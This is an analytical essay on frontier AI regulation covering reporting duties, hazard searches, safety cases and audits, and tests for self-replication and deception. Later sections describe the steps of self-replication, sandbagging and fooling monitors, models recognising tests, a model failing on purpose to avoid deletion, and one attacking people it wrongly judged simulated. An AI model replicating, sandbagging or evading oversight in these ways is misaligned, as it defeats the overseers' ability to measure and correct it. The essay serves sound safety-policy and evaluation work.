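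China named replication early. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024 and revised a year later, described a risk that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to take control from people. The committee issued the framework as guidance, without penalties, so naming the risk created no duty to address it.

### What developers have to report

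Reporting duties matter more than the rest of these laws for hazards that nobody has named, because an unexplained incident may be the first sign of one. The Code of Practice sets deadlines that depend on the harm. They run from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement:

- Two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model's copying of its own weights out of secure storage.
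- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations.

A model that escapes with its weights is reportable in Europe even if it hurts nobody. California and New York require a report of stolen or escaped weights only if someone dies or is injured, but they can require a report of deception even if it causes no harm. Europe's Code sets no specific deadline for reporting deception. A signatory that caught its model deceiving it would probably have to update its risk report to the AI Office, but the Code allows a "reasonable amount of time" for that.

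The early text of the federal bill, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), drops the injury requirement in the American laws. It counts any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and any loss of control, as a critical safety incident. This is a clear improvement because officials could learn about an escaped model in time to act.

Singer and Phillips-Robins note that California's bar for reporting is much higher than in earlier drafts of the bill. This reduces paperwork for developers, but it also gives officials less information about harms that may come later. An American report gives the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A report under the Code must eventually include the chain of events, a root cause analysis, and any related pattern the signatory has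 noticed, such as a series of near misses. If a new hazard has caused a few odd failures but no injuries, only the European report would cover them, and only after a serious incident has occurred.

The American state laws cover what happens inside a company better than the AI Act does. Both states require large developers to send officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they agree on another schedule. The developers' published frameworks must also cover the risk that a model will get around oversight while employees are using it. These requirements are useful for replication and deception, which can happen before a model is released. The AI Act's research exemption may leave part of the period before release uncovered.

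### Three hazards under four texts

The table brings these readings together. New York shares a row with California because the relevant definitions are identical.

| Text | Replication | Deception of the developer | $1.2 billion in small thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 3(65) and 55 | Covered if it meets the definition of systemic risk | Covered if it meets the definition | Doubtful if weaker models can do the same |
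| EU Code of Practice | Named under loss of control; escape with the weights reportable within five days | Named under loss of control; no reporting deadline unless harm follows | Left to the search for other risks |
| *SB 53* and the RAISE Act | Covered as evading control if it could cause a catastrophe; usually reportable only after injury | Named; reportable without harm if catastrophic risk has increased | Outside, unless the thefts are a single incident |
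| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Covered as in California; loss of control reportable without injury | Named as an incident | Outside, unless the thefts are a single incident |

Every row covers replication and deception at least partly, but not the small thefts. Although theft is among the oldest hazards known to law, these thefts are left out because the harm comes as many small losses.

### Why legislators close the list

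With a closed list, a company knows what it has to plan for. California's legislators took the terms murder, assault, extortion and theft from criminal law, where courts have spent centuries defining them. A lawyer can therefore tell a developer with fair confidence whether its framework covers what the law requires, but could not do the same if the law referred to "risks to society as a whole".

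Looking for risks that no law names would also be expensive. The Code's appendix gives non-exhaustive lists of 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies and 13 other factors as possible sources of systemic risk. A company that examined only pairs of these 37 sources would have 666 combinations. Each risk it identified would need its own scenarios, evaluations and estimates. The largest developers could afford this, but they would spend part of the money on remote possibilities while known dangers, such as help with biological weapons, still needed work.

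The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the three states' approach, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The states fix the list of disasters but let developers choose their tests and safeguards, so a developer can adopt a better test for replication without waiting for a new law.

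Proportionality is the best argument for the high thresholds. Officials who receive thousands of reports about trivial faults may miss a serious one. Smaller harms also have other remedies. The firms with padded invoices could sue, and prosecutors could investigate the fraud. The amended RAISE Act states that its duties are additional to those under other laws, so those laws still apply to an accounting agent outside its definition.

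But those remedies mostly apply after somebody has noticed the harm, and the single-incident condition excludes the harms that are hardest to notice. Such harms can be large. Contaminated heparin and Vioxx, for example, both harmed patients one at a time, in many different places. Neither disaster included a single incident that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, so a drug law with California's definition would not have covered either.

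AI models make this kind of harm more likely because millions of people can use identical copies. A fault that injures one user in 100,000 would injure 1,000 people among 100 million users, and probably no two of them would know each other. The EU's definition handles this better because it counts a risk's spread at scale as a factor in whether the risk is systemic. An American legislature could get the same result by applying its threshold to the total damage from one model over a year. The threshold could then stay high, and no one would need to argue about what counts as an incident.

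A law can use a closed list of harms for some provisions and an open one for others. Penalties and emergency orders have severe consequences for companies, so there is a good case for tying them to defined harms, with a quick procedure for adding more. Reporting burdens companies much less. A bill introduced in the House in June 2026 would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), so the warning would come when a capability is discovered rather than after an injury. A law could also require developers to report any serious behaviour they cannot explain, whether or not it is on a list. Most of these reports would turn out not to matter, and the state would need enough technical staff to recognise the few that did.

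## Duties to search for unlisted hazards, and whether developers search

A duty to report unexplained behaviour applies only after the behaviour has occurred. A law can also require developers to search for hazards beforehand, including ones that no list mentions. This is a type of management-based regulation. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes it from other regulation by the stage at which the law intervenes. A law can prescribe what a company does, such as fitting a particular filter to a chimney, or limit the result, such as the amount of smoke. Management-based regulation intervenes earlier, while the company is planning, and requires it to study its own hazards and decide how to control them.

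American food inspection shows why governments turned to this method. Inspectors used to look at and smell carcasses ("poke and sniff"), which could not detect microbes. Laboratory tests could, but companies sometimes had to ship the meat before the results arrived. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture therefore required meat and poultry companies to write safety plans. A company has to work out what could contaminate the food at each stage of its process and choose the points where it can control the danger. It has to set a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and record whether it keeps to those limits. The regulations give examples of hazards but leave each company to identify its own.

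Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach suits industries where companies differ too much for one prescribed method to work and where officials cannot easily measure the harm they want to prevent. Frontier AI fits both conditions. It has few developers, but their technology changes quickly, and Coglianese and Lazer treat change over time as a kind of variety. Officials also cannot measure how close a developer has come to a catastrophe that has never happened. Similarly, after an accident in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, American regulators required chemical plants to analyse what could go wrong in each process, because no laboratory test could show whether a plant handled its chemicals safely.

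Some laws require companies only to plan. A Massachusetts law, for example, makes them look for ways to use fewer toxic chemicals but does not make them adopt any. In one survey, about 80 per cent of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. The law probably worked because using fewer chemicals often saves money. An AI developer that discovers a new hazard is more likely to face a delay or an expensive repair, so a law on AI would have to require a response as well as a search.

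### Why a company may prefer not to look

Requiring a response can discourage the search. Coglianese and Lazer give an example in which a company has a 10 per cent chance of finding an improvement worth $1 million to it. The search is worth $100,000 on average, so the company will do it voluntarily if it costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance of finding a danger to the public that the regulator will make the company spend $2 million to correct. The expected value becomes

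0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000

and the company would rather not search, even if searching were free.

A penalty for failing to search can correct this, but officials have to notice the failure. If they have a 10 per cent chance of noticing, the company will search only if the fine exceeds $1 million, which is the maximum penalty for a violation under California's *SB 53*. A frontier developer might lose far more than $2 million by delaying a model, so the fine would have to be much larger or the chance of detection much higher.

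A company can also search badly on purpose. Coglianese and Lazer warn that some companies will treat planning as a formality and leave out hazards that are expensive to fix and that inspectors are unlikely to find. Management-based regulation relies on a company's own experts because they can see dangers that outsiders would miss, and those are the dangers the company can most easily hide.

The early food plans justified some of this concern. The Food and Drug Administration inspected fish processors once a year, and on about half of those visits the product line it had chosen to inspect was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the requirement took effect, most fish processors had no plan that complied. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors at every meat plant, but they could judge only whether a company followed its plan, not whether the plan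 was any good. Officials in two of the department's offices said they would need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. An AI regulator would have far fewer plans to read, but it could also lack people able to judge them.

### How to look for a hazard nobody has listed

Engineers have several methods for finding unlisted hazards, many of which Ziosi and colleagues describe. In the structured what-if technique, people who know a system go through it with prompts such as "timing" and "amount", and ask what would happen if something went differently.

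The invented case of the agent that escaped through a backup service shows how this could work. A team reviewing the customer's network might ask what would happen if the backup ran at the wrong time, and then what would happen if it copied more than it should. The second question leads them to ask which files the backup could reach, and someone would notice that these include the agent's own weights, even if nobody on the team had heard of an AI system escaping this way.

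A hazard and operability study is more systematic. The team applies words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each parameter of a system, then looks for the causes and consequences of each departure from the design. This works well for a pipe in a chemical plant, where the designer intended a particular flow, so "more flow" has a clear meaning. It is harder to use on a general-purpose model, because nobody specified how good it should be at hacking or persuasion. Ziosi and colleagues note that engineers developed these methods for systems with clear boundaries and predictable behaviour.

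A team can also work backwards from an outcome. In a fishbone diagram, the outcome is the fish's head and the possible causes are its bones. If the outcome is "a copy of our model is running on a server we do not control", the causes might include theft by an outsider, a disloyal employee, a misdirected backup and a model that copies itself. The team then asks what each cause would require and whether anything would stop it.

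This method is good for finding new routes to a known harm, which is all the backup case requires. It is less useful for finding new kinds of harm, because someone has to specify the outcome first. A chemist drawing such a diagram for refrigerators in 1960 would not have put a hole in the ozone layer at the top. A what-if question about how long the gas would last might have worked slightly better, although answering it would have taken years of research.

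Ziosi and colleagues cite two further warnings from Koessler and Schuett, who studied how such techniques could apply to AI developers. Fishbone diagrams work poorly for causes that reinforce one another, such as competition between developers. Published lists of AI risks help a team avoid obvious omissions but can give a false impression of completeness. Databases of past incidents have a similar weakness, since they rely on voluntary reports and tend to contain incidents that attracted publicity.

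These methods all depend on people reasoning about the system, whereas open-ended red-teaming examines the model's actual behaviour. Testers look for risks, or routes to harm, that nobody has specified. Most red-teaming instead gives them a target, such as getting the model to explain how to make a weapon. In an open-ended test, they might give an agent a week of ordinary office work and then examine everything it did that the work did not require.

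According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a developer seriously committed to finding unknown risks would have both its own staff and outsiders search for them before releasing a model. It would also state how much time, access and expertise each team had, and explain why that was enough.

Testers still have to recognise a danger when they see one. The valsartan manufacturer Huahai had an unexplained peak on its charts for years and dismissed it as noise. A developer therefore also needs a rule requiring someone to investigate unexplained results, even if they look harmless.

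### How the Nimrod safety case became paperwork

Once a team has found hazards, somebody has to decide whether the system is safe enough to use. A safety case is the developer's structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The main claim might be that an agent cannot copy itself out of the company's network. Smaller claims would support it, such as that the agent cannot read its own weights and that the network blocks large transfers, and test results would support each of these.

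According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and industries from carmaking to health care have adopted them since. Safety cases are attractive for unlisted hazards because the developer has to argue that the whole system is safe. A reviewer can reject the argument for ignoring a danger, even one that no regulation names.

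The Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft had a safety case. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a team at the Ministry of Defence wrote it, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry, Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had "missed the key dangers".

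*Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the inquiry's finding that the Nimrod safety case took nearly four years, ending in March 2005, and cost more than £400,000. But the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a matter of ticking boxes.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the accident. The danger could therefore have been found, but nobody found it despite a formal process, four years of work and an outside adviser. The inquiry also found problems with "a significant proportion" of the ministry's safety cases, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. In December 2009 the government accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations, including a new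 approach to safety cases, according to Haddon-Cave's statement *Nimrod Review* (2009).

An AI developer could easily make the same assumption. If a new model is a modest improvement on one that millions of people have used without disaster, the staff who write its safety case will probably expect it to be safe too. But the improvement may be just large enough to give the model a dangerous ability.

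### Safety cases for frontier AI

Feakins and colleagues, who study safety engineering at the University of York, worry that safety cases for frontier AI could also become "paper safety". In established industries, engineers begin a safety case when they begin the design and update it until they retire the system. Frontier AI researchers have mostly proposed writing a case for a finished model and arguing that it is safe to release because tests found no serious problem.

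Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines. An engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and the tests before its release are only part of the argument that it is safe. For AI, such decisions might include removing information about weapons from the training data, or rejecting a new design because it would make the model's reasoning harder to follow.

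They also find gaps in the arguments themselves. One published template lists evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why that evidence is enough. A reviewer would look in that explanation for unstated assumptions that could hide an unlisted hazard, such as the assumption that attackers will use only the tools the testers tried.

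Developers also lack an agreed way to decide which hazards belong in a safety case. An influential proposal focuses on catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a fault such as a wrongly specified goal counts as a hazard only once it could do that much harm. If so, a developer could leave the fault out of the case while its effects were still small, when it is best studied.

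Starting earlier would not solve everything. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that traditional safety cases rely on precise specifications and known ways of failing, whereas developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it. Lee and colleagues therefore want developers to update the case as they discover new capabilities. This is compatible with the York critique, and it suggests that if testing reveals an ability the safety case did not consider, the developer should have to reopen the case before releasing the model.

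Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes a more basic objection, which Feakins and colleagues report. He thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case involves collecting evidence throughout development. But the Nimrod inquiry gives Greenblatt's objection some support, because people who have to argue that a system is safe may start by believing it. A developer could reduce this problem by paying a second team to argue that the model is dangerous.

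### What twelve developers have promised

The best evidence on whether developers commit to searching comes from the study by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. They examined the safety frameworks of twelve developers, the kind of document that *SB 53* requires large developers to publish.

The study used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, a developer could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. A score of 0 meant that the framework did not mention the subject, 25 meant limited information, and 75 meant substantial detail with minor gaps. A promise that a company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may". One researcher scored each criterion, and two others checked the results for consistency.

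The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. Anthropic scored 26, 21, 41 and 49 per cent on these, for an overall score of 34 per cent, the highest of the twelve. The median was 18 per cent. The table also shows scores for watching for new risks after a model's release, which the study counted as part of reducing risk.

| Developer | Overall | Identifying risks | Watching for new risks after release |
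|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 5% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 10% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 63% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 5% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 5% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 25% |

Nine of the twelve developers scored 0 for finding unknown risks before release, and none scored above 10 per cent. Amazon and G42 indicated that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks", but no developer committed to a process for finding them. They also all scored 10 per cent or less for having a way to incorporate red-teaming results into their accounts of how harm might occur, so a tester could find a new risk without the framework requiring anyone to act on it.

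In an early version of its framework, OpenAI acknowledged that its list of risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and assigned a dedicated workstream to identifying new categories. The later version that Stelling and colleagues assessed dropped this commitment. Since OpenAI once made the commitment, it is hard to argue that making one is impractical.

Some frameworks also make it difficult to add a new hazard. OpenAI and Meta stand out for publishing criteria that a risk must meet before they include it, including that the risk should be measurable. This is sensible for a company that wants to set clear limits, but a newly discovered hazard rarely has an accepted measure. Cohere excluded self-replication partly because research on it was immature. That may be reasonable for a company whose models are well behind the leaders, but leaders who reasoned the same way would exclude hazards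 because nobody had studied them enough.

The scores measure what companies publish, which may not match what they do. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 research paper but received no credit for it, because its framework did not commit to continuing it. Companies can also break their promises. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. The study checked whether a framework described a process but did not assess the quality of that process.

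SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, the company that came third. Three of the study's authors had helped to develop the ideal framework it used as a benchmark. These connections are a reason for caution about the overall ranking, but they do little to explain the finding on unknown risks, where G42 did almost as badly as everyone else.

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, and in several places their commitments became vaguer. xAI replaced a commitment to external testing of its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give outside testers certain information. Google DeepMind had listed the kinds of evidence it would use to monitor a model after release, but its new version referred only to "post-market monitoring". Neither company added a commitment to search for unknown risks.

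Anthropic published a new version of its framework in February 2026, after the assessment had ended. The company dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally and explained its reasons at length. The study's scores for Anthropic apply to the May 2025 version, not the current one.

A developer may also have duties that its public framework does not mention. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must follow the Code's process for identifying further systemic risks, and they send their frameworks to the AI Office. In California, officials can do little if a developer does not search for unlisted hazards and never promised to.

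### Who could check the search

One remedy, proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), is for independent experts to verify developers' claims and assess their practices, using confidential information about models, training and decisions. The auditors would examine the whole company, including models that only its employees use. An audit's conclusions would expire when the assumptions behind them stopped being true, for example after a major change to the model.

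Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. The second uses more confidential information and relies less on the company's own statements, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. This seriously limits a duty to search, because a company's strongest temptation is to hide what it found.

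Developers often promise narrower audits. According to Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic's 2025 framework provided for outside reviews about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer could confirm that the company had followed its own method without asking what the method left out. At Northern Rock, for instance, regulators approved internal models that estimated how many borrowers would default, but the danger came from the bank's lenders. It would help to let auditors choose their own measures and widen their inquiries when something unexpected appears, as Brundage and colleagues propose.

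Auditors could also test how well a developer searches. Suppose two teams examine the same model separately. The first finds 20 hazards and the second finds 15, of which 10 are the same. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so it probably finds about half of all those present. This gives an estimated total of

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The teams found 25 different hazards between them, so about five probably remain. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The calculation works only if the teams search independently and the hazards are about equally easy to find. Two teams with the same training will tend to miss the same hazards, which makes the estimate too low, and the estimate leaves out any hazard that neither team could recognise. But a large estimate of missed hazards would still be a good reason to keep searching.

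Coglianese and Lazer warn that private auditors have reason to be lenient because they want to satisfy the companies that pay them, and the Nimrod's independent adviser did not prevent a bad safety case. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and new ways of paying for audits. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

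A regulator does not depend on developers for its fees, and it can compare them with one another. If four developers list a hazard and a fifth does not, an official can ask the fifth why, even without knowing much about the hazard. Lee and colleagues propose a registry of safety cases that would make such comparisons easier. The comparison fails if every developer has copied the same list. The regulator therefore also needs people who look for hazards themselves, such as the foresight unit that the Code's drafting chairs wanted at the AI Office.

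Regulators can examine a company's plan before it takes effect or wait for an inspection. Canada approved fish processors' safety plans in advance, while the United States, which had fewer resources for the work, checked them later. Coglianese and Lazer favour early involvement where it is hard to specify in advance what a good plan contains, and a plan for finding unknown hazards is especially hard to specify. Because there are only a handful of leading AI developers, a regulator could review each one's search before a major release. It would do better to approve the search method than the resulting list of hazards, because an approved list would soon be out of date and would give the developer an official reason to stop looking.

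## Replication and deception as things to test for

When a law or code names a hazard, an inspector needs something to check. Replication is an ability, so the inspector can ask for a test, and a model that has copied itself once under realistic conditions has shown that it can. Deception is harder to inspect because the danger depends more on whether a model tends to deceive people than on whether it can, and a deceptive model may falsify the results of tests for that tendency.

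### Breaking replication into steps

To replicate without help, a model has to obtain computing power and a copy of its weights, run the copy on the new machine and keep it running when somebody tries to remove it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested more than 30 frontier systems since 2023, built a benchmark called RepliBench around these steps. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. One RepliBench task is to pass the identity checks that financial services require of new customers, and another is to buy computing power from a cloud provider.

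UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models exceeded 60 per cent. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at getting a copy running and keeping access to the machine. AISI had simplified the tasks and thought the models of that time were unlikely to replicate under real conditions.

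A model can do well on the separate steps and still rarely complete the whole chain. Suppose it succeeds at each of five steps 80 per cent of the time. It then completes all five in

0.8⁵ = 33 per cent

of its attempts. But if it can try each step three times, and the attempts are independent, its chance of getting through a step rises to 99.2 per cent and its chance of completing the chain to 96 per cent. An inspector therefore has to ask whether the testers let the model try again. A real replicator probably could, unless its first failure alerted somebody.

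A system card is a developer's report of its own tests on a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, states that the model matched or beat Claude Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the card. Hacking skill helps a model obtain machines to run on, so these results are evidence about one step of replication. The card also rates as "low" the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had raised this rating from "very low" in the card for Mythos 5.1, because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. The ratings combine ability, tendency and safeguards, so an inspector cannot infer from "low" whether the model can copy itself.

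In October, two Anthropic researchers published more direct results in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026). They tested whether models could spread across cheap devices such as television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters completed many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

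The simplifications were substantial. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security steps. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), critics also objected that the experiments did not show self-replication because the model controlling them ran elsewhere. This objection matters for a law that names replication. If a copy depends on a controlling model on someone's server, officials can stop it by switching off the server, and a developer could argue that the model had not replicated. The inspector needs a definition that settles such cases before the test begins.

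Several tests for replication thus exist, though none is agreed on. *SOCK* (2025) offers another, with five tasks that use ordinary command-line tools and produce a single score for a model's overall ability to replicate. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* lists self-replication among seven areas that developers should evaluate. But without an agreed test, a developer can choose the one on which its model shows the least ability to replicate.

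### What a low score can hide

A fair test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because a model that fails might succeed with different tools, different instructions or more time. Testers use the term "under-elicitation" for failing to draw out what a model can do.

A model's tools can matter as much as the model itself. A scaffold is software around a model that lets it use tools or divide a task into parts. AISI found that the best scaffolds in late 2024 raised average success on a benchmark of software engineering problems by almost 40 per cent, compared with the best models using only a basic scaffold. A customer, or someone who stole the model, could add such a scaffold months after the developer recorded the lower score.

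Evidence that models fail at a task also goes out of date. OpenAI reported in 2024 that its model GPT-4o scored 0 per cent on replication tasks in 100 trials, although it completed some of the substeps. By the 3/n formula used in drug trials, 100 failures rule out a success rate above about 3 per cent on those tasks with that equipment. They were little help in predicting how quickly later models would learn to combine the substeps.

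A model may also refuse to try. Wizwand's *Autonomous replication on target-1 (citrusdrop) API model runs*, a page on a website that collects benchmark results, gives figures that appear to come from the same study as the four-machine experiment. A run succeeds if the model produces a copy that responds. In the last column, every refusal counts as a failure.

| Model | Released | Runs | Runs without a refusal | Success when the model did not refuse | Success across all runs |
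|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 36 | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 50 | 47 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 43 | 37 | 16% | 14% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 127 | 85 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 40 | 36 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 82 | 36 | 33% | 15% |

GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so counting refusals as failures cuts its success rate from 33 to 15 per cent. The lower figure may be the better guide for a customer who asks once, but it is the wrong one for judging what a thief could do with stolen weights, because the thief could retrain the model to stop refusing. Developers can address this by testing a version without the usual safety training, as Anthropic did when it measured how well Opus 5.5 could run a simulated influence campaign. An inspector could ask for the same in a replication test, and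 for refusals to be reported separately.

Scores can also mislead because models cheat. UK AISI built an automated monitor to look for cheating in its tests and treats the number of cases it found as a lower bound. In one cyber evaluation that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, the model tried so persistently to get at the testing system that it set off a security alert. The final score would have shown only a failure, which is much less informative than the model's conduct.

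### Benchmarks that leave both hazards out

A developer's compliance file might contain thousands of test results but none on replication or deception. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined six benchmarks with a total of 194,955 questions. Leading developers commonly report most of these benchmarks. The six include MMLU, a collection of exam questions on 57 subjects, and BBQ, a test of social bias.

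Prandi and colleagues drew up a list of 13 capabilities and 9 tendencies from the EU's Code of Practice and had an AI model label 194,955 questions by which of these they tested. They first compared the model's labels with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions, and the two agreed well. None of the questions tested a model's ability to evade human oversight, to replicate or improve itself, or to carry out AI research, and none tested for collusion with other AI systems.

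They then grouped the results under the Code's four specified risks. Only 844 questions, or 0.4 per cent of the total, covered loss of control, and 813 of these were about misalignment with human values. Most of the 813 were philosophy exam questions about ethical theories, so a model could answer them all correctly and still deceive its developer. Coverage of harmful manipulation appeared to be 88 per cent, but mainly because the study counted ordinary factual questions as tests of whether a model makes things up.

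The study is about general benchmarks, which test subjects such as history and chemistry and would not be expected to measure self-replication. Specialist tests such as RepliBench already existed, so the claim that developers are "flying blind" goes too far. But an inspector can use the finding as a simple first check, because a developer that relies on standard benchmarks alone has no evidence on either hazard and could not use them to meet the Code's testing duties.

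### Testing for deception

Testers can measure a model's ability to deceive by telling it to deceive. AISI did this with sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. It found that models could sandbag subtly when prompted, including models several generations behind the leaders. Models could fool an automated monitor more easily on harder tasks, because a poor result on a hard task looks like an honest mistake.

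The evidence on models' tendency to sandbag without instructions is more reassuring. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests and found no model reasoning about an intention to underperform. In a few cases, models noticed that they were in a test and acted differently. AISI cautioned that its monitor might have missed some sandbagging.

The result can change when a model has a reason to do badly. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though nobody had told it to preserve itself. The two findings are compatible, because most of AISI's tests probably gave models no such motive. A developer's tests for dangerous abilities might give them one, since a high score can lead to restrictions or more training.

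Deception is a problem for every other test. A low replication score could mean that the model cannot replicate itself, refused to, lacked the right tools or deliberately failed. Repeating the same test will not show which explanation is correct.

Tests of tendency are also limited because testers can try only some situations. When testing for an ability, they can concentrate on the conditions most favourable to success, but a tendency may appear only in situations they have not tried. UK AISI found that two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research. It called this its most encouraging finding, but added that it had tested a limited number of scenarios and could not rule out that the models had behaved differently because they had detected the test.

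### How often models suspect a test

Evaluation awareness has increased as models have become more capable. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that it rose from 1 or 2 per cent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 per cent in some experimental models. Some models reasoned about "what the grader wants" or searched for the file that would mark their work.

A model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so. IAPS cites AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor, but disclosed any awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. A tester who counted only what the model wrote would have concluded that awareness was falling.

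UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports the highest figure so far. In 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

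These percentages come from different tests and counting methods, so they do not form a single trend. A model can also consider that it might be in a test and then dismiss the idea. Still, a tester can no longer assume that a leading model will mistake an artificial situation for a real one.

### Suspecting a test and acting on it

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters to an inspector only if it changes what the model does. A student who notices the examiner may cheat less, or may never have intended to cheat. In its published principles, Anthropic asks its Claude models to behave consistently whether or not they think they are being tested, and allows them to mention the suspicion. A model that always behaved consistently could recognise every test without making any of them less valid.

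The most direct evidence comes from experiments that change only a model's awareness of being tested. Hobbhahn reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when this awareness was removed and decreased when it was added. Ordinary tests therefore made at least those models look better behaved than they would have been if unaware of the test.

Believing that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied why Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real people during an AISI evaluation in July 2026. When they recreated the situation, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They therefore advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour because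 the model believed it was in a simulation. This is good advice, since a model that harms people whenever it wrongly decides they are unreal is dangerous in ordinary use.

Anthropic has some evidence on how often awareness of being tested affects Mythos 5.2's choices. In its automated audits, an investigator with tools for examining a model's internal workings reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

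The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that these figures show neither the direction nor the size of the effect. The criticism is fair, because the choice in question might be to behave better, to behave worse or only to handle the task more cautiously. An inspector would need to compare the rate of bad behaviour with awareness to the rate without it, and the 43 per cent figure gives neither rate.

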